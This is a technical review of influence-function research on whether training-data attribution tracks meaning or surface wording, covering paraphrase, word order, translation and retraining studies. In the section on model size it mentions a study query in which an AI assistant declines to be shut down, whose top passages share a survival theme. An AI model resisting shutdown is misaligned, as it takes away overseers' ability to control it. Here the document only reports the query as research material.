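Some evidence from another setting suggests that influence can depend heavily on a shared name. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential training sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France, in a GPT-2-type model trained on Wikipedia. About 66% of those sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. These percentages don't carry over to Liu and Penn's scores, because the queries were whole facts and the gradients were normalised, which favours very short texts. But they make it plausible that an influence score for "Alexander" largely reflects the presence of the name.

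It is also unclear whether influence should be invariant. A model trained on a passive sentence learns something about passive wording as well as about Alexander. If retraining on the passive sentence raised the probability of the name less than retraining on the original did, an accurate influence score would be lower for the passive sentence. An invariant score would then mislead someone tracing the model's behaviour to its data.

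### Emphasis and other changes of meaning

Liu and Penn describe the rewordings as "ostensibly meaning-preserving". The claim that they preserve meaning is close to true by definition in Liu and Penn's narrow sense of meaning, but it is doubtful in a broader sense, especially for the cleft. "It was The Magic Flute that Mozart composed" suggests that, among the works under discussion, he composed only that one. The dataset also contains "Mozart composed Don Giovanni", whose cleft suggests the same about that opera. The two clefts therefore need different contexts, although the original sentences can be used together in one.

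Topicalization suggests a contrast. For example, "Persia, Alexander conquered" leads readers to expect a place he didn't conquer. The passive can also change the meaning when the object is a plural without an article. "Galileo built telescopes" is about some telescopes, but "Telescopes were built by Galileo" can sound like a claim about telescopes in general. The dataset has several such sentences, including ones about aqueducts, vaccines and nocturnes.

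These shifts matter more here than in the similarity task. Liu and Penn explain entity invariance partly in terms of importance. If a measure scores the subject as important to a sentence, it should score the same entity as equally important to the reworded sentence. But the rewordings change how prominent the subject is. The passive moves Alexander into a phrase that a writer could drop, leaving "Persia was conquered". A measure that tracked prominence well would give the passive a lower score, so it would fail the test even though the lower score was reasonable.

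Stricter rewriting rules would help with some of this. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses a language model to convert sentences between active and passive. The model must preserve every name, number, tense and quantifier, the scope of any negation, and the sentence's truth conditions, and it must flag sentences that can't be converted. Liu and Penn's prompt contained only an instruction and an example. Preserving truth conditions wouldn't prevent changes in emphasis, though, because sentences with the same truth conditions can still emphasize different things.

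Liu and Penn discuss a related limit, which is that some rewordings may be easier to withstand because they have a simpler structure or are more common in the pretraining data. Liu and Penn would like to test more forms and balance these factors better, but they note that these aims conflict because each new form brings its own structure and frequency.

### The missing comparison with the original

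The entity score subtracts the original sentence's score, $s(e,b)$, but this has no effect on Friedman's test, which uses only the order of the scores within each sentence. For a given sentence, the same $s(e,b)$ is subtracted for all four rewordings, so their order doesn't change. Suppose the rewordings have influence scores of 7, 5, 4 and 6 and the original's score is 10. The differences are −3, −5, −6 and −4, which are in the same order as the scores. They would also be in that order if the original's score were 1,000.

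The test therefore compares the rewordings only with each other, not with the original. This is the standard on Liu and Penn's poster, where a true semantic model's behaviour "should be indistinguishable between any of the four transformations". Under the paper's stricter standard, the relation between "John" and "John threw the ball" should be the same as the relation between "John" and each rewording.

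The published scores don't meet that stronger requirement. With influence and real names, the rewording scored below the original in 195 of 200 cases. The original scored above all four of its rewordings for 48 of the 50 sentences, compared with about ten if form made no difference. The rewording scored below the original in 187 cases for sBERT and in 175 for influence with made-up names.

The sign of each score shows whether the rewording was above or below the original, so one can work out the original's rank and rerun Friedman's test with five forms instead of four. With five forms, chance alone produces a test statistic above 9.5 about 5% of the time.

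| Measure | $\chi^2$, four rewordings | $\chi^2$, original included | $W$, original included |
|---|---|---|---|
| sBERT | 32.57 | 101.8 | 0.51 |
| Influence | 0.17 | 90.4 | 0.45 |
| Influence, made-up names | 11.71 | 64.5 | 0.32 |

Including the original changes the result for influence from no detectable difference to a p-value of about $10^{-18}$, and leaves influence only slightly less sensitive to form than sBERT. Liu and Penn write that all the transformations suppressed influence relative to the original, but they don't treat this as a failure of invariance. Their finding holds only among the four new forms, none of which has a consistent advantage over the others.

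The published tables give only differences, so the relative size of the drop is unknown. A fall of 10 million could be a small part of the original's score or nearly all of it.

### Position as a possible cause

The original is the only one of the five forms that begins with the entity, which could explain why it scores highest, though Liu and Penn's data can't test this hypothesis. When the query is just "Alexander", GPT-2 has to produce the name with nothing in front of it. Training on "Alexander conquered Persia" teaches the model to do exactly this, whereas training on "Persia was conquered by Alexander" teaches it to produce the name after a verb and "by". Grosse and colleagues report word-order effects in much larger models too.

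GPT-2's vocabulary may add to the effect. It has separate tokens for a word at the start of a text and for the same word after a space. "Alexander" would then be the same token in the query and the original, but a different token in all four rewordings. That would produce a large gap between the original and the rewordings but little difference among the rewordings, which is the pattern in the real-name data.

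The results for made-up names loosely fit this account. GPT-2 probably splits a name like "Zorvik" into several tokens, and the later tokens can be the same wherever the name appears. This should make the original's advantage less reliable, and the original does come first less often, for 41 sentences instead of 48. But the made-up names differ in other ways too, and nobody has checked whether the tokens explain the change.

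Padding could also matter, because Liu and Penn don't say whether the filler tokens counted towards the loss. A name that is a single token has no earlier token to predict it from, so it can have a log-probability only if the code adds a start marker or counts the padding. If the padding counts, the original resembles the bare name more than the rewordings do, because it is shorter and has more filler. But if padding were the whole cause, topicalization, which adds little more than a comma, should lose less than the cleft, which adds three words. The real-name ranks don't show this pattern, so padding is at most part of the cause.

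The other explanation is that something about the original affects both kinds of model. In the original, the name is the grammatical subject, comes first and makes up a larger share of the text, and the wording is plain. sBERT processes the whole sentence at once, yet it also ranks the original above nearly all the rewordings. Left-to-right prediction can't explain sBERT's ranking, so it may not fully explain GPT-2's.

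### A non-significant result and equality

Even for the comparison among the four rewordings, the p-value of 0.983 doesn't establish that they are equal. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one. Liu and Penn acknowledge this, writing that the absence of a difference "would imply (but not prove)" some resilience.

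They also argue that the p-values for sBERT and influence lie at opposite extremes, which makes the contrast one of kind rather than degree. But if form had no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 would be about equally likely, so 0.98 would be no more likely than 0.40. The very small test statistic counts against a strong shared preference like sBERT's, but much less against a weak one. If the 50 sentences split evenly over which of two forms scores higher, the 90% confidence interval for the true share favoring one form would still run from about 38% to 62%, so a moderate preference for either form would remain possible.

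Equivalence testing addresses this problem. The researcher decides how large a difference would matter and sets a lower and an upper bound. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is below the lower bound and one of the hypothesis that it is above the upper bound. If the researcher rejects both hypotheses, the difference is probably too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, this gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds.

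Tomek and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the heart rates of two small groups, which do not differ significantly in an ordinary test (p = 0.28). An equivalence test with bounds of ±3 beats per minute does not show that they are equivalent either, so the data are inconclusive. With many more measurements, the groups pass the equivalence test. A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the bounds when the sample is large enough to reveal a very small effect.

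An equivalence test could change the comparison between influence and sBERT. The median sBERT scores of the best and worst forms differ by only 0.034, on a cosine scale from −1 to 1. A difference this small can still produce a tiny p-value, because Friedman's test measures how consistently the sentences agree. If researchers had decided beforehand that differences under 0.05 were negligible, sBERT might pass an equivalence test. Influence might fail one despite its large p-value, because its scores vary so much within sentences.

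Choosing the bounds is the hard part. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing them on the smallest effect of interest and fixing them in advance. Raw influence units don't help set the bounds because their scale is uncertain. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A ratio of influence scores would cancel an unknown constant factor, but it makes sense only when both scores are positive.

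The gap in influence between related and unrelated sentences might be a better yardstick. One could measure how much more influence "Alexander" has on "Alexander conquered Persia" than on "Chopin composed nocturnes", and require rewording to change the score by less than a tenth of that gap. A tenth is arbitrary, but readers could see what it means and disagree with it.

### What the made-up names change

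Liu and Penn suggest that the forms differ significantly only with made-up names because, with real names, the model can draw on its pretraining data. Either the information in the data about these people or the variety of ways it is phrased may make the model less sensitive to differences in grammar. Liu and Penn add that the patterns the model has learned aren't robust to "an innocuous change in the semantic arguments", meaning a change of name, and they give this as a reason not to rank influence above sBERT.

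If they are right, the finding supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the abstract. A reader who has never heard of Zorvik can still understand "Zorvik climbed Everest" and turn it into the passive. An ability that works only for famous people would reflect knowledge about those people rather than a general grasp of what sentences mean.

But the evidence that the names made a difference is weak. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005) describes the common mistake of comparing two analyses, one significant and one not, without testing whether their results differ. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example in which two identical experiments produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would regard the first as nothing and the second as strong evidence. The estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard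 errors from zero, but since both are uncertain, the difference between them is only about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which could easily be chance.

A rough version of the same check is possible here. It takes the difference between the two analyses' rank sums for each form, adds up the squared differences, scales the total as in Friedman's formula, and halves it because both analyses contribute noise. Comparing real with made-up names gives 6.6 (p ≈ 0.09), so the two sets of scores may reflect the same weak preference, which showed up in one sample and not in the other. Comparing influence with sBERT on real names gives 17.5 (p ≈ 0.0006). The calculation treats the two sets of ranks as independent, which is only approximately right, but it suggests that the contrast with sBERT is real even if the effect of the names is not.

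Liu and Penn tested the made-up names, such as "Zorvik", only with influence. Without sBERT scores for the same names, one can't tell whether changing the names affects influence in particular or would affect any measure.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

The simplest useful experiment would keep the existing sentences and change the query from the subject to the object, "Persia", which comes first in the passive and topicalized sentences and last in the original. If position explains the earlier result, those two rewordings should score above the original. If the original still scores highest, the cause is more likely to be its plain wording or its length.

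One could also reword the sentence while keeping the name at the start, as in "Alexander was the one who conquered Persia", or move the name away from the start while keeping the original clause intact, as in "We know that Alexander conquered Persia". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, builds separate datasets for wording and position. One pair of datasets contrasts active with passive sentences, another changes only which of two people the sentence mentions first, and a set of eight moves a target item through eight positions in a list.

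One example in that paper also shows how easy it is to confuse position with role. The paper pairs "John gave a drink to Mary" with "John was given a drink by Mary" and describes the roles as preserved, but John gives the drink in the first sentence and receives it in the second. Although the sentences are not paraphrases, they would be a good control for entity invariance because the name stays in place while the event changes. They could distinguish a measure of meaning, which should respond to that change, from one that registers only the name and its position.

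The comparison with sBERT needs a single model for both measures, and Liu and Penn say that they would have to rework either the influence code or sBERT to get one. It may be easier to apply the representation-based methods that Sun and colleagues describe to the fine-tuned GPT-2, taking the cosine between its hidden states for the name and for each sentence. This would not require changing the influence code. If changes in form affected those cosines as little as they affect the influence scores, the invariance would be due to GPT-2 rather than to influence functions.

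A convincing test would combine these controls with an equivalence test that includes the original sentence. It would use more than 50 sentences and set the equivalence bounds in advance. The results would support Liu and Penn's conclusion if influence stayed within the bounds for every rewording, whether the names were real or made up, and moved outside them when the roles were reversed.

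## Word order, translation and model size

Liu and Penn's sentences can't separate the effect of a name's position from that of the wording. Grosse and colleagues had already varied position and wording separately in 2023, in the first study to apply influence functions to large language models. They used four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In most experiments, they scanned at least ten million pretraining passages of 512 tokens each.

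### An invented president

Researchers noticed the effect of order while reading real passages. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently contained a phrase like the prompt, followed by the name. For the larger models, the wording of these passages varied a lot, but the phrase still came before the name.

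To test this, they wrote short training texts and computed how much influence each would have. The formula needs only a text's gradient, so it can score a text that the model never saw in training. They also invented the facts, so that the model would have to learn a new association. One fact was that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and the query's completion was the name. The other was that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium, and the completion was the two ingredients. The results followed the same pattern for both facts.

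| Training text | Influence on the completion |
|---|---|
| Reworded, same meaning, completion phrase after the rest | Stays high |
| Completion phrase removed | Nearly zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated text | Nearly zero |
| Same meaning, completion phrase before the rest | Much lower, but not zero |
| Completion phrase first, key prompt phrase removed | About the same as in the row above |

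The sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" has no more influence than a text that mentions him without the presidency. The remaining influence seems to come from the name as a string of tokens, and the estimate provides no evidence that the model would connect the name with the office. The paper's abstract says that influence decays to near zero when the order flips. This is slightly too strong, because the reversed sentence still has as much influence as the name alone.

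This experiment changes the meaning as well as the wording, a control that Liu and Penn's entity test lacks. Influence survives rewording and drops when the meaning changes, as a measure of meaning should, but only if the completion phrase comes last. A reversed sentence that states the same fact does not keep its influence. The experiment uses two invented facts and a set of hand-written variants, so it gives little indication of how often a typical paraphrase would keep its influence.

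### English before Mandarin

The same effect appears in translation. In one query, the prompt was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog and the completion was its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential passages contained English statements followed by their Mandarin translations. When Grosse and colleagues put the Mandarin first in these passages without changing the content, influence fell by at least a factor of ten, and some of the remaining scores were small enough to be noise. They found the same trend at different model sizes.

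The example printed in full has a smaller drop. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage about a singer's career scored 0.116 with the English first. Taken literally, one more copy of the passage in training would make the Mandarin completion about 12% more probable. With the Mandarin first, the score was 0.030, roughly a quarter as much. The Mandarin text without any English scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence may come just from having more Mandarin text in training. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, close to a tenfold drop. The subtraction is rough, because removing the English also changes the context in which the model predicts the Mandarin.

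### Why the order matters

A left-to-right model trained on "A then B" learns to predict B after reading A, whereas one trained on "B then A" learns to predict A after reading B. The gradients for these two predictions need not point in the same direction.

A very small model makes the point exactly. Suppose it predicts each word only from the previous one, and gives the word $y$ after the word $x$ the score

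$$b_y + W_{yx}.$$

The number $b_y$ makes $y$ more or less likely everywhere, and $W_{yx}$ makes it more or less likely after $x$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the query is the word B after the word A, its gradient involves all the $b$ values and the entries of $W$ for words that follow A. The gradient of the text "B then A" involves the $b$ values and the entries of $W$ for words that follow B or begin a text, so the two gradients overlap only in $b$.

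With a vocabulary of 1,000 words that are all equally likely at first, the plain dot products with the query's gradient are as follows.

| Training text | Dot product |
|---|---|
| A then B | 1.997 |
| B then A | 0.998 |
| B alone | 0.999 |
| A alone | −0.001 |

Putting A after B adds nothing to the effect of B alone, as in the Astrobia experiment. The calculation leaves out curvature, and the model can't share what it learns between different entries of $W$, though a deep network could in principle.

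Grosse and colleagues hypothesize about why learning a fact in one word order doesn't seem to help deep networks produce it in the reverse order. The lower layers process words the model has already read, and the top layers work out the details of the next word. When the model reads "The first President of the United States was", the lower layers represent the office and the top layers have to produce "George Washington". Training on "George Washington was the first President of the United States" updates the lower layers' representation of the name and the top layers' prediction of the office. Unless the layers share weights, neither update directly helps the model produce the name after the office.

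The scores from Grosse and colleagues could miss some of what a model shares between word orders. They cover only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token's vector separately, and leave out the word vectors and the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Many language models use the same table of word vectors to read words and to predict them, so what a model learns from reading a name could affect how it predicts that name. Grosse and colleagues also caution that full training might generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes that the estimate misses.

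### Reversed facts in actual training

Training experiments suggest that the estimate is right about this. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". When a question reverses the order, the models give the correct name no higher probability than a random one, and larger models do no better. The proposed explanation is close to the one above, that an update on "A is B" depends on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether it will later need to predict A from B.

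*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to the order of the training text, and finds that the models it tested can handle inverse relations. It used controlled training data built from a knowledge graph, a set of entities linked by known relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in the two directions. The paper also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, are less sensitive to reversal.

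*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that people rarely use sentences as reversible statements. Saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness makes a different point from saying that a physical illness is the same as a mental one. This is a good reason not to treat every reversed sentence as a paraphrase, and it also applies to the changes of emphasis in Liu and Penn's rewordings. The objection applies less to the Astrobia sentence, since only one person can be a country's first president, and hardly at all to a passage whose two halves are translations of each other.

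The low influence score of a reversed sentence seems correct for tracing a model's behaviour to its data. The sentence states the same fact, but training on it does little to make the model produce that fact in the other direction.

The order of the names may also contribute to the passive's low influence in Liu and Penn's similarity task. It can't be the whole explanation, because "Persia" also comes first in their topicalized sentence, which scored higher.

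### English passages and translated queries

Translation gives a stricter test of whether influence depends on shared words, because an English passage and a Korean query have almost none in common. Grosse and colleagues used two English queries, a conversation in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down and a simple factual completion about water. They found the ten most influential English passages for each query and model. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and computed the influence of the same passages on the translations.

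In the 810-million-parameter model, the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence rose gradually with model size and was highest in the largest model. Because the passages were chosen for their high scores with the English queries, lower scores with the translations are expected at any size. The rise with size is therefore more informative than the gap between languages. However, the rise is based on two queries and ten passages per query, with a separate set of ten for each model. Some of it could be due to the larger models' passages, which tended to share a theme with the query instead of a phrase.

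These results are consistent with the Mandarin experiment, because a large model can connect texts across languages and still learn little about translating into Mandarin from passages in which the Mandarin comes first.

### Shared words at 810 million parameters, shared themes at 52 billion

Later papers describe the study by Grosse and colleagues in two ways that are hard to reconcile, and Sindlinger and colleagues do both in one paper. When discussing related work, they say the influence measured in the study depends on surface features instead of meaning. When discussing limitations, they cite the same study as evidence that influence functions find more abstract structures in larger models. The examples in the original study show that how much influence depends on surface features varies with the size of the model and the kind of query.

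| Query | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant declines to be shut down | Israeli coalition politics, with the words "continue existing" | A spaceship's computer, Hal, talks to a crew that has to leave |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips that secure an elevator | A calculation of average numbers of friends |
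| Binary search code with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another language |
| How inflation is measured | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index |

For the query about shutting down, the smallest model's top 20 passages all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or nothing to do with its subject. The largest model's top passages had few words in common with the query, but they shared a theme of wanting to survive or stay. Another query prompted the assistant to invent a comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies.

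This change doesn't appear for simple facts or famous quotations. For the inflation query, even the smallest model's top passages often contain the information needed to complete the sentence. For famous quotations, the top 100 passages at every model size include nearly the same text as the query. A passage can hardly be relevant to these queries without sharing words with them, so the results can't show whether influence depends on wording or meaning.

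The largest model also shows both kinds of influence. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the lowest or the highest third of its layers, the top passage for the inflation query named the Consumer Price Index. With only the middle third, the top passage discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income without naming the index. The total score sums the contributions of all layers, so it mixes matches in wording with matches in theme.

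On open-ended queries, "surface-level" is therefore a fair description of the 810-million-parameter model and "more abstract" is a fair description of the 52-billion-parameter model, but neither describes the study as a whole. There is less evidence for the two middle sizes, since the detailed comparisons of passages mostly contrast the smallest model with the largest. Liu and Penn used GPT-2, and every version of it is far closer in size to the smallest of these models than to the largest. If the pattern carries over, shared words should strongly affect Liu and Penn's scores.

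The comparison calls for some caution because the examples were selected. They illustrate a pattern that Grosse and colleagues saw in longer lists, and some of the passages shown for the largest model are its second or third most influential. The researchers also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages reflect errors in the method or real influence. For the smallest model's word problem, they skipped five passages that mostly repeated words such as "add". To get a less selective view, they asked crowdworkers to read the top passages for seven queries, and the crowdworkers judged most of the passages relevant.

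Another possible cause is how surprising the query is. Many of the completions came from an assistant based on a model larger than any of the four. A small model probably assigns a very low probability to an odd phrase like "ball-in-a-cup", so the phrase would have a large gradient, which could raise the score of any passage that repeats it. The small model's scores tend to be larger. Its top passage for the Bieber query scored 2.570, while the largest model's scored 0.096. Choosing completions to which every model assigns about the same probability would help separate this effect from a difference in how the models generalise.

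Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applied 12 attribution methods to seven fine-tuned language models on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, separate text encoders or shared words. Methods of different kinds agreed little, and their agreement varied by task but was stable across model families and sizes. If influence moved steadily from shared words to shared themes as models grew, one might expect gradient methods to agree less with word-overlap methods in larger models.

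Both findings can be true. Schoenegger and Roth mostly correlate scores or rankings over a whole fine-tuning set, while Grosse and colleagues read the few highest-scoring passages out of millions of pretraining passages. Most passages have almost no influence on a given query, so the top of the list can change completely while barely changing the overall correlation. But the newer result is a reason to doubt that a larger model makes influence scores more semantic in general.

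### Translated words and the missing sentence tests

Kreer and colleagues use the Bayesian influence function to compare single tokens in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The token pairs whose losses rise and fall together most closely include "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". These pairs share a meaning but almost no spelling, so the measure can connect translations and synonyms in a fairly small model.

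This can be consistent with the near-zero influence across languages in the 810-million-parameter model, because Kreer and colleagues use correlations. Correlations remove the size of each token's response, so two tokens can correlate strongly even if training on one would barely change the model's prediction of the other. Their model is also larger, and French is closer to English than Korean or Turkish is. They give example pairs but don't count how often translations outrank unrelated words. The pairs also don't show what happens to whole sentences, where word order also matters.

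*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) measures how simulated parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations, influences a multilingual model's predictions. It compares cases where the model wrongly copies the source word with cases where it translates correctly, in order to find the parameters behind each behaviour. It doesn't compare the influence of a sentence with that of its translation.

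A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether a training sentence keeps its influence after being paraphrased or translated, though such tests may exist. The main evidence on large models is still the 2023 study, which used two invented facts, one translation query, and two queries translated into Korean and Turkish. For those last two, the training passages stayed in English. The influence formula is symmetric between query and training passage when both are scored in full, but the study scored only the completions of these queries, so the results don't show what translating the training data would do.

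A good test would also need retraining, because equal influence isn't necessarily correct. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained models on English text translated from other languages and found that they predicted native English text less well. Each source language left its own "dialect" in the translations, and translation quality was the strongest predictor of how well the model did. Even a translation that keeps the meaning can teach a model something different from what a native speaker would have written.

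## Retraining tests of what influential sentences share with a query

Retraining can show whether the sentences that an influence function ranks highest matter to a model. Comparing those sentences with the query shows whether they share its words, structure or content. Two studies from 2026 do both for grammar, where words and structure are easier to tell apart, and one of them also covers facts. Older work on facts examines whether the most influential passages state the fact.

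### Removing the most influential sentences

Dai and colleagues studied how a language model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the construction in question. They took 15 phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability.

The number of correct pairs changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The query is a smooth substitute. For a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and its ungrammatical partner $x^-$, the margin and the loss are

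$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)\nabla m$, so a pair between which the model has no preference ($m=0$) has a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.007. The query for each phenomenon averages this loss over 307 to 462 pairs, so it gives most weight to pairs where the model's preference is weak.

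Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each model and phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by normalised influence and used hand-written rules to discard those that contained the construction. They then retrained the model without the top 60,000 remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. The new model had the same starting parameters and saw the remaining data in the same order. They tested it on sentence pairs they had not used in the ranking.

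For comparison, they retrained without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and without the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores against the words of the query pairs. Neither group contained the construction. The table gives the five models' average accuracy, in per cent, for six of the phenomena.

| Grammatical / ungrammatical | Random removed | BM25 removed | Influential removed |
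|---|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Should I ever join? / I should ever join | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

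For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy fell further without the influential sentences than without the random ones. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 sentences caused an extra drop of less than two points or none at all, except for questions with "ever", where the extra drop was ten points.

Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others. The sentences identified by the influence function were therefore not just ones that help with English in general.

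The largest drops need to be interpreted more cautiously. A model that knows nothing about a rule should get about half the pairs right, unless something else biases its choice. Without the influential sentences, the models got only 6.3% of the "herself" pairs right, so they had acquired a strong preference for the wrong form. The way the removed sentences were selected could cause this. If 100 sentences favour the right form and 100 favour the wrong one, removing the 50 that most strongly favour the right form leaves 50 for it and 100 against it. The models hadn't learned this construction well even before the removal, and Dai and colleagues accept that in such cases the removal may only shift preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates. The drops for well-learned rules, such as the nine points for "that grocery store", are smaller but better evidence that the models learned the rule from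 the removed sentences.

For the five phenomena with enough examples, another test removed 60,000 random sentences that did contain the construction. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lacked it. However, the comparison favours the influential sentences, because they came from the top of a ranking and the others were chosen at random. Many examples of the construction also remained, from 13% of them in one case to 87% in another.

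### Shared words and shared structure

Dai and colleagues first used BM25 scores to measure the words that the influential sentences shared with the queries. Their average score was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences, and about half that of the BM25 group.

They then measured each sentence's structural coverage, which is the fraction of the structural conditions in a construction's recognition rule that the sentence meets. For example, one phenomenon involves a reflexive pronoun that agrees with a subject containing a relative clause. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has the reflexive and a subject for its verb, but no relative clause, so it meets one of the two conditions. Across 11 phenomena, influential sentences had a median of 4.7 times the structural coverage of random ones, with a range from 1.3 to 62. The comparison leaves out the other four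 phenomena because the measure could hardly vary there. In nine of the 11, the influential sentences also had higher coverage than the BM25 group.

These results favor structure over words less clearly than they appear to, because some of the structural conditions only test for particular words. For the pairs with "only", the one condition is that the sentence contains "only". For negation, the sentence must contain "not", "cannot" or "n't", and for one kind of noun agreement it must contain "this", "that", "these" or "those". Such a match would barely affect a BM25 score, because BM25 gives common words little weight and adds up matches over the vocabulary of several hundred sentence pairs. The results therefore rule out a general overlap in vocabulary as the explanation, but influence could still depend heavily on one or two function words. The passive provides better evidence for structure,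 because any passive verb meets its condition.

The rules also miss some examples of the constructions. In "It is not positioned to compete with those products", a determiner agrees with its noun, but the sentence counts as lacking the construction because "products" isn't on BLiMP's list of nouns. For determiner–noun agreement, the passive and one kind of subject–verb agreement, the rules exclude only sentences that use the construction with the benchmark's own words. A model that learns how to use "those horses" from "those products" is still generalising, but only modestly.

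### Models trained without a grammatical property

Sindlinger and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting by removing every sentence they could find with some property, such as a reflexive pronoun. They trained one model on the full data and a second on what remained. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference. For each of these queries, they then checked how many of the first model's ten most influential sentences had the property.

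To rank a training sentence $z$, they subtracted its influence on the wrong sentence of a pair from its influence on the right one:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z,s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z,s^-).$$

A training sentence that supports both equally scores zero, so the ranking should reflect whatever distinguishes the right sentence. The table shows what percentage of the top ten sentences have the property, for a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim ignores curvature, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it in different ways.

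| Property | Right / wrong sentence | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few / all cars | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negative context | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Order of words in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

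BM25 was scored in the same way, and every sentence in its top ten had a reflexive. The subtraction makes this easy. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in a single word, so the subtraction leaves only a search for "himself", and nearly any sentence with "himself" counts as having a reflexive. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other two properties.

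Influence isn't necessarily mistaken about 70% of the reflexive sentences, since many of the others contained partial cues. A model might learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to a masculine subject. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without the ten top-ranked sentences, so they can't tell whether those sentences mattered. The sentences plausibly did matter, because removing sentences without the construction did considerable harm in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

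The percentages also depend on the criterion for whether a model has learned a query. The main analysis sums the tokens' log-probabilities, which favours shorter sentences. Dividing by length instead raises K-FAC's result for reflexives from 30.3% to 46.2% and lowers that for words like "anymore" from 50.9% to 27.5%, though only eight queries remain in the second case. K-FAC came first for all four properties under either criterion. Each model also comes from a single training run, so chance may explain why one model got some queries right that the other got wrong.

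### Models trained without a fact

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model could pick the right answer from a list for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, phrasing each fact three ways. They used only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points for a model trained on a mixed collection of openly licensed text, and by 3.2 for one trained on Wikipedia. This left 52 and 261 facts, respectively, that only the full model knew.

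For those facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the mixed collection, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. TrackStar had the highest share, with K-FAC close behind. For the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top sentences mostly named only one entity. Some expressed the right relation for the wrong country, such as one about the capital of Germany for a query about France, and some contained "capital of" but neither entity.

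On facts, BM25 did worse than influence, again because of the subtraction. The statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" both contain "Paris", so the subtraction cancels that word's contribution, and a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially.

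The researchers counted a top-ten sentence as a success only if it named both entities. But before retraining, for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they had also removed sentences that named only one of the two. Some of the sentences counted as failures could therefore be among those whose removal made the model lose the fact.

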